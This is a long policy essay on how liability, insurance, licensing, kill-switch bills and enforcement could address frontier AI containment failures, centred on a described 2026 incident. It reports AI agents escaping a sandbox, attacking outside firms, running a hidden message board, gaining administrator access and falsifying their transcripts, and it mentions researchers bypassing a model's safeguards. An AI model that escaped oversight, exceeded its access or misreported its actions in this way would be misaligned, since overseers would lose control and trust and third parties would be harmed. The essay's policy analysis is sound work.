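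Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability was attracting more support by October, though it might discourage open-source models or push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It also might not work, and for catastrophes the reason is simple and mathematical.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose that its assets are A, that a catastrophe would cause harm H, and that the chance of one in a given year is p. Even if courts always hold the company liable, the most it can expect to pay is:

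p × the smaller of H and A

Suppose a containment failure would cause $1 trillion in harm, the company has $200 billion in assets, and the probability of a failure is 0.1% a year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $200 million. Victims bear the other $800 million. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* describes how claimants against bankrupt corporations have had to accept "pennies on the dollar". In this example they would get at most 20 cents on the dollar, and less if they had to share the assets with other creditors.

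Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk for a year would be worthwhile for society, but it would save the company only $200 million in expected liability. The company has even less incentive to limit the damage. An emergency system that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save society an expected $700 million a year, but it would save the company nothing because the company would go bankrupt either way. A start-up with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay just $1 million a year for the same trillion-dollar risk, so a large developer might be tempted to put its most dangerous tests in a small subsidiary.

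Strict liability can do worse than negligence here, as Shavell showed in 1986. Suppose a $150 million precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, it would lower the company's expected liability from $200 million to $100 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat this precaution as reasonable care, buying it would save the company the full $200 million. Negligence's advantage depends on courts setting the right standard and on victims being able to prove a breach, and neither is certain with a new technology.

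### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would hold AI companies liable for catastrophic risks. Weil's main proposal is that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil would collect these damages before a catastrophe because no court can collect after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer.

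Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct and deter others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that courts could not practically make it pay for.
- CP is the claimant's own compensation.
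- CT is the total expected harm that courts could make the defendant pay for.
- EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the harms the defendant could pay for.

Suppose the company above, with $800 million of expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, has $40 million of expected ordinary harm. One of its agents escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's booking system, costing the hospital $10 million. A better sandbox would have protected the hospital and also reduced the risk of a catastrophe, so EP is 0.6, against an average of 0.4. The hospital's punitive damages are $800 million × ($10 million / $40 million) × (0.6 / 0.4), or $300 million. If a customer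 lost the same amount because the agent made an accounting error, EP would be only 0.1, because fixing accounting errors does little to prevent catastrophes, and the customer would get $50 million in punitive damages.

Without these weights, a developer might save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while doing nothing about the larger danger. With them, damages for the July attack would probably be high, because the monitors that could have stopped it could also stop a worse escape.

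The formula works only if CT is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but also suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. If juries did that, the claimants' shares would add up to about N after any accident. A developer with a one-in-four chance of an accident would then expect to pay a quarter of what it should.

Estimating N is much harder. Weil would have experts test whether a model could cause particular catastrophes, estimate how likely it is to cause each one, and add up the expected harm. The jury could rely only on what a reasonable person could have known when the developer trained or released the model.

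In Weil's example, training and releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and the developer pays a millionth of the value of humanity. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the developer owes $80 billion. If the chance was one in 100 million, it owes $800 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about the chance by that factor of 100. At one in 100,000, it owes $800 billion, which the company above couldn't pay, so Weil's remedy can run into the judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve.

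### Constitutional and practical objections

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, acknowledges that existing law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that never happened. Courts couldn't easily change these rules for AI alone, so Weil expects legislation would be necessary. In California, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and must generally connect that misconduct to someone senior in the company.

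A statute would still have to satisfy the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The hospital's award would be 30 times its compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case, and nearly all of N is harm to such people.

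Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. However, the court later stressed that the potential harm it had considered was harm to the claimant. A legislature could try to avoid this limit by having the state collect the money as a civil penalty, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

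*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that punitive damages would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal" about which precautions to take. Weil's plan also requires a near miss and a claimant who wins compensation, and he accepts that it would deter little if developers expect few warning incidents. The incidents of 2026 make that less of a worry for hacking, but Hugging Face doesn't want to sue and might lose under the economic-loss rule if it did. Without an award of compensation, a court could not add punitive damages.

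### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would charge a developer for risk before anything went wrong. If the company above had to buy $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could offer a discount for better sandboxes or refuse to cover a test with the monitors off. Weil would require more cover as a model's dangerous abilities increased, as predicted before training and measured before release. A developer that underestimated the danger would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to share the risk.

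In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm its customer would never have to pay for. In California, insurance also couldn't replace the punitive damages Weil proposes, because public policy forbids insurers from paying them.

Finding an insurer is a bigger problem. At the end of 2024, American property and liability insurers had a surplus of roughly $1.1 trillion to support all their policies, including those for fires, hurricanes and car crashes. An AI catastrophe that caused $1 trillion in damage could use up almost all of it.

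Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, and the nonprofits cite this warning in their California lawsuit. It appeared in the company's prospectus, which became public on 26 October (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and again in an amended filing on 10 November. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits from investors, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But it adds strong evidence that a compulsory-insurance law can't simply require developers to buy unlimited cover.

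Insurance has already fallen short on much smaller claims. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for litigation. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That money can pay for a lawsuit, but setting it aside doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because it was already among the company's assets.

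Wilkins reports in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* that three large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and unlike most house fires, a single flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo are trying to fill the gap, according to Trout, who works for one of their competitors. Semafor notes that insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s and largely adapted by raising premiums and covering less. This suggests they could also adapt to ordinary AI accidents, but covering less would not solve the problem of catastrophic losses.

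### The nuclear model

Congress dealt with a similar shortage of insurance when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear reactor, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* summarises the system as strict liability with shared public and private insurance. Congress added the strict liability in 1966, when it provided for operators to waive most of their defences after a serious accident.

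Reactor operators have since taken over most of the government's share. A large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if that money runs out. The Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in 1978.

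*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses (2024)* proposes making frontier AI developers strictly liable for defined catastrophic events, up to a limit, with nobody else liable. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would know their maximum loss. Someone would have to define which events qualify, and a definition based on mass-casualty weapons or critical infrastructure would probably exclude the July attack.

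The cap makes insurance possible but removes much of the deterrence. With a limit of $16 billion and the same 0.1% risk, a company would expect to pay $16 million a year for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, less than a tenth of what it would expect to pay with no cap and no insurance. Sharing the bill still gives nuclear operators a reason to watch each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A similar arrangement for AI would require developers to let direct competitors examine their most secret models.

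*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover the losses that private insurers can't and charge developers according to their risk. In the example, an $800 million annual fee for losses above $200 billion would restore the missing incentive without a near miss or a lawsuit. However, the government would also have to estimate the annual probability of such a loss. If it was 1% instead of 0.1%, the fee should be $8 billion. Like private insurers, the government also couldn't pay claims after human extinction.

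CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages while insurers gather better data on losses and independent organisations check AI systems against agreed standards. This staged approach makes sense because a backstop priced too low would subsidise the riskiest developers.

Congress has always used regulation as well as liability to keep reactors safe. An operator needs a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. If Congress copied only the liability cap for AI, it would reduce what developers pay for a catastrophe without giving any regulator the power to prevent one.

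## Licensing, pre-release approval and shutdown powers

Licensing laws require a company to get permission before it starts a dangerous activity. Pre-release approval is narrower and applies when a developer wants to put a model on the market. A shutdown power lets the government stop a model that is already running. No American law requires a licence to train, test or release a frontier model, but several bills in Congress would introduce one.

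Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless, so the developer wins if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licensing law, the developer has to show that its precautions are good enough before it can proceed. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A check just before wide use would have come too late for the July incident.

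### When a developer would need permission

A law could require approval at any of four points.

| Trigger | What a regulator could check | Effect on the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's security, its plans and the abilities it expects the model to have | Indirect: a training licence could have set conditions for later tests |
| Internal use | The model's measured abilities, the sandbox and the monitoring | Direct, if the rule covered tests as well as everyday work |
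| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | None |
| Continued operation | Incidents, monitoring records and compliance with the licence | Possible: a regulator that knew about the May and June warnings could have suspended the tests |

Requiring approval only at release would not have applied to the systems involved in the July attack. OpenAI would never have applied for approval of its research model, and a licence to sell GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the test configuration. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. That restriction did not change how OpenAI ran its own tests.

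Requiring approval before release could even increase the risk. To get approval, a developer would have to show what its model can do, which is what OpenAI was trying to measure in July. A law that led to more hacking tests without setting rules for running them would create more opportunities for a model to escape.

A rule on internal use that applied only once employees started using a model for their work would not cover earlier tests, which developers run partly to decide whether their staff can safely use the model. A better rule would apply before anyone connects a powerful model to software tools, even inside a sandbox.

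### What the federal government can do now

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

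National security officials had until 1 August to set up the review, including a classified process for deciding which models it covers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) cites a White House official who said the deadline had been met, but adds that the government had not published the text. By 3 August the White House was inviting companies to review the framework, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

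Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to take two models offline. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

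Commerce lifted the controls almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release and to quickly share information about ways around its safeguards. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but did not specify what would lead it to do so.

Export controls are a poor tool for containment failures because they govern who gets a technology, not how its owner runs it. A similar order to OpenAI might have barred foreign employees from the research model but let their American colleagues run the same test in the same sandbox. The June order's rationale was also hard to defend. Anthropic found that less capable models could reproduce the Amazon results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A licensing statute could at least set the criteria in advance and give the company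 a way to appeal.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

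The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. If an outside auditor asked why a company had left its monitors off during a hacking test, the government could not use the accord to fine the company for ignoring the question. After what happened to Anthropic in June, though, the companies may not feel entirely free to refuse.

### Five bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals as the three serious frontier AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two other bills deal with emergency shutdown and with banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

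| Bill | Trigger | Regulator | Powers and sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation of advanced models | New Commerce regulator | Can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Trahan has revised the bill introduced in July |
| MONITOR Act | Release | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Introduced by Sen. Schiff on 3 December |
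| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release | Commerce | Safety standards, blocking power, emergency stop orders, civil penalties and liability to third parties | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Imminent or catastrophic risk | Federal government | Developers must be able to slow or stop their models, and the government can order it | Introduced in the House in July |
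| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban on superintelligence and its listed precursors; pause on advanced development | Introduced in September |

None of the five is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Eleven other or related AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, published her own six principles for governing frontier AI in October (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

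Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His order rejects licensing, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in how administration officials have talked about AI risks since Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

### The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

The original FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. It set requirements based on the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

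That version is the least prescriptive of the three main proposals. It would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards. This would give the regulator flexibility, but its decisions to block models could be hard to defend in court. A developer could argue that the decision was arbitrary because there was no rule setting out what it should have done differently.

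Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is more like drug approval, since nobody could release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Its weakness for containment is that it requires approval only for release, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's July test. In September Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A monitor with access to internal tests could have done much more about the July test than an official reviewing an application for release.

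Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would work better. But competition could lower standards, because a developer that chooses its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims already rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself.

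Outside testers can also cause escapes. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, an outside vendor gave Anthropic's models the internet access that led to intrusions at three companies. Verifiers would therefore have to meet the same containment rules as the developers they check.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published the discussion draft. It is the only one of the three proposals Transformer covers that has formal support from both parties.

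An evaluator working at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could have asked about the agent that reached the internet in May, without waiting for the company to file a report. The evaluator could also have seen that the July test was running without the monitors. But a law that only required tests before "internal deployment" might not regulate the tests themselves. To address containment, the standards would have to cover how developers and evaluators run the tests.

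The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. It wouldn't matter that nobody at OpenAI meant to break in. If Congress didn't add a sale requirement, it also wouldn't matter that the research model had no customers. Congress would have to make clear, though, that victims can recover purely financial losses, which made up much of the damage in July.

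The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people.

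Some people in the industry support such limits. By early August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies had signed a statement asking the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

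A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would miss improvements that come from better methods. Either kind of limit would mainly provide more time by slowing growth. A model within the limit can still escape a badly built sandbox, so the oversight requirement would do more to prevent another incident like the one in July.

The bill's delayed start is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers could run tests like OpenAI's without meeting the main requirements until September 2028.

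### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require frontier developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models if there was an imminent or catastrophic risk. It would also authorise the government to restrict or shut down a risky model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in the Senate in September.

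The ability to throttle a model is useful because shutting it down can hurt people who depend on it. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, its business customers were neither warned nor consulted. If a hospital uses an agent to manage appointments, a regulator might prefer to cut off the agent's access to outside networks and leave the booking system running.

But a kill switch would have added little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its models but didn't understand early enough what they were doing. A government order would also have depended on someone reporting the escape to the government, which Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to ensure.

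A shutdown switch can't stop copies of a model on other people's servers, so a useful law would require developers to secure the model's weights as well as test the switch regularly.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

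The pause might well have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI might never have been allowed to build the research model, but it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work. A developer can get a licence by taking good precautions, but it can't get an exemption from a complete ban that way, so a ban makes most sense if no precautions would be enough. The evidence from July doesn't show that precautions would be inadequate, since OpenAI's existing monitors would probably have caught the agents in time.

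The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Senators said in mid-September that neither it nor the other main Senate AI bills were advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be closer to the SAFE AI Act's limits on automated research.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

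In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because calling it an "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. State attorneys general who use advertising law against escaped AI agents are in a position similar to the FDA's in 1937.

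Drug companies now need permission for testing as well. Before giving a new drug to people, a company generally has to send the FDA its earlier results and its trial plan, then wait 30 days while the agency decides whether to stop the trial. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before flying a prototype, and a nuclear operator needs permission before building a reactor. These industries show that a regulator can control dangerous testing without banning it.

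Licensing avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a regulator can refuse a licence regardless of how much the developer could pay in damages after a catastrophe. It also doesn't depend on a victim being willing to sue.

### No agreed safety test

The comparison with medicines is weak in one respect, because nobody has an equivalent test for a frontier model. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and engineers can calculate how much stress a wing will bear. An evaluator can prove that a model is able to break into a computer by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, since the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. No developer could get a licence if the law demanded proof that a model is safe in every situation, but a licence based on a few passed tests may give little assurance of safety.

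This objection is much stronger against licensing a model for release than against licensing a test. An inspector can check whether the test machines have a route to the internet, whether the monitors are on and whether someone will answer an alert, and none of these checks requires predicting everything a model might do. A hidden software flaw could still let an agent out, but an inspection would catch the more basic mistakes.

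Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens may be a better comparison for AI developers than drug companies. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps Ebola or anthrax must register with the government and accept inspections. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made an army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, suspend its research on such pathogens, partly because of problems decontaminating its wastewater, although officials reported no danger to the public. A regulator with the same power over AI tests could have stopped OpenAI's tests after the May escape if it had known about the escape.

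### Who would check the developers

In comments on a federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Otherwise, it could delay safe models or approve dangerous ones it didn't understand.

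Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its approval gave passengers a reason to trust an aircraft that had a fatal design problem. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after many other countries had done so.

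The small number of developers makes the staffing problem more manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. CAISI has some relevant experience, having checked Anthropic's new safeguard after the June shutdown and called it "extraordinarily strong". A few dozen well-paid inspectors might be enough to watch the most dangerous tests at five companies, though they could not approve every AI product in the country.

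Critics also fear that the largest companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models before American policy moved towards published safety frameworks. A company with thousands of employees can handle a long application more easily than a start-up can. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by requiring licences only for models with dangerous abilities, but a start-up that builds such a model should not be exempt because it is small.

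Companies can also use their influence to weaken regulation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is a good reason to be suspicious of whoever drafts a bill, but a weak argument against licensing, because a law with no approval power would give the companies even more freedom.

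### Foreign developers and open models

An American licensing requirement can't stop a company in China from training or testing a model. It could stop that company from selling access to the model in the United States, but anyone might be able to download an open-weight version. According to Spencer Fane, five senators warned in August that the administration's unpredictable restrictions were making Chinese open models more attractive. If approval took a year, American developers could lose customers to competitors with weaker safeguards.

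That is a reason to decide on releases quickly, but a much weaker reason to leave internal tests unregulated, because isolating a test machine or keeping the monitors on doesn't take a product away from customers. These precautions might slow research a little, but so did Anthropic's pause in training after its own intrusions.

Approval before release is especially important for open-weight models because it is the last chance to stop them. Suspending a licence does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence for an open-weight model than for one the developer can switch off after release.

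## How the rules would be enforced

California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had detected an intruder but didn't know whose it was, and no government official was monitoring the test. If OpenAI hadn't discovered that its agents were involved, or hadn't disclosed it, the attack might never have been traced to the company.

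### Finding out

A regulator normally doesn't have the logs that contain most of the evidence of a containment failure. The victim's logs show what an intruder did, and the developer's logs show which agent did it.

Many other victims may have learned about their intrusions from OpenAI. By 30 September the company had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The recipients were organisations whose security controls a model had bypassed, or whose websites or services it had disrupted or otherwise affected. Each recipient can now search its records, complain to a regulator or consider suing. But OpenAI decided whom to notify after reviewing its own agents' activity, so any organisation it missed may still not know it was affected.

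Detection could also get harder. Boone reports that California's complaint cites recent OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer whose agents hide what they are doing could honestly tell a regulator that it has had no incidents.

### Getting the evidence

Some of the evidence was lost in early July, before the attack began, when OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had crashed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, says the rebuild wiped a message board the agents had been using since May. The coalition describes this as a side effect, not an attempt to hide anything.

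OpenAI probably had no legal duty to save the message board. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeal court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible. A lawsuit was clearly probable by 3 August, when 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records. Only a fixed rule on keeping agent logs would help preserve evidence of an earlier failure that looks like an ordinary technical fault.

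California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A subpoena lets the attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can argue that his demands are irrelevant or too broad.

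California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI supplied little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information.

The lawsuit gives the state stronger powers to obtain evidence. Its lawyers can question OpenAI's engineers under oath and demand the agents' transcripts. If OpenAI disobeys a judge's order to produce evidence, the judge can fine it or, in a serious case, treat a disputed fact as proved. OpenAI can still ask the judge to restrict who sees trade secrets or details that would help someone carry out an attack.

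OpenAI may also try to withhold parts of its internal investigation as confidential legal work. Capital One tried this after a 2019 data breach, but a federal court ordered it to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. That decision doesn't bind a California judge, but it suggests that OpenAI can't protect CrowdStrike's findings just by sending them through its lawyers.

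Someone will also have to check whether the logs are reliable. The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and agents falsified some of their transcripts in July. An expert could compare OpenAI's records with the actions that Hugging Face recovered independently. An escape that stayed inside OpenAI's network would leave no outside record for comparison.

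### Employees who speak up

An engineer may know about an escape long before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against some employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the sandbox might have to argue that their job qualifies. It doesn't cover contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

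The employee must also reasonably believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Someone who saw an agent reach the internet in May might have had trouble showing a danger on that scale. California's general whistleblower law would probably have been more useful, because it protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a suspected violation of law, such as a break-in at another company.

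Neither law clearly protects an employee who shares information with a private evaluator. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research during their review of the July attack. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust.

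The public can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, which do not include METR. Companies need to control information about security flaws, but governments that rely on outside evaluators should protect employees who give those evaluators truthful information within the scope of an agreed review.

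### Checking what developers report

SB 53 relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that government bodies check whether those claims are true and whether the safety practices work. It says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

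SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that it requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same criticism and quotes Governor Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough." An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

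Illinois kept that idea, and its audits will check whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that promised to monitor every hacking test but didn't. But if the developer made no promises about internal tests, the auditor might have nothing to report.

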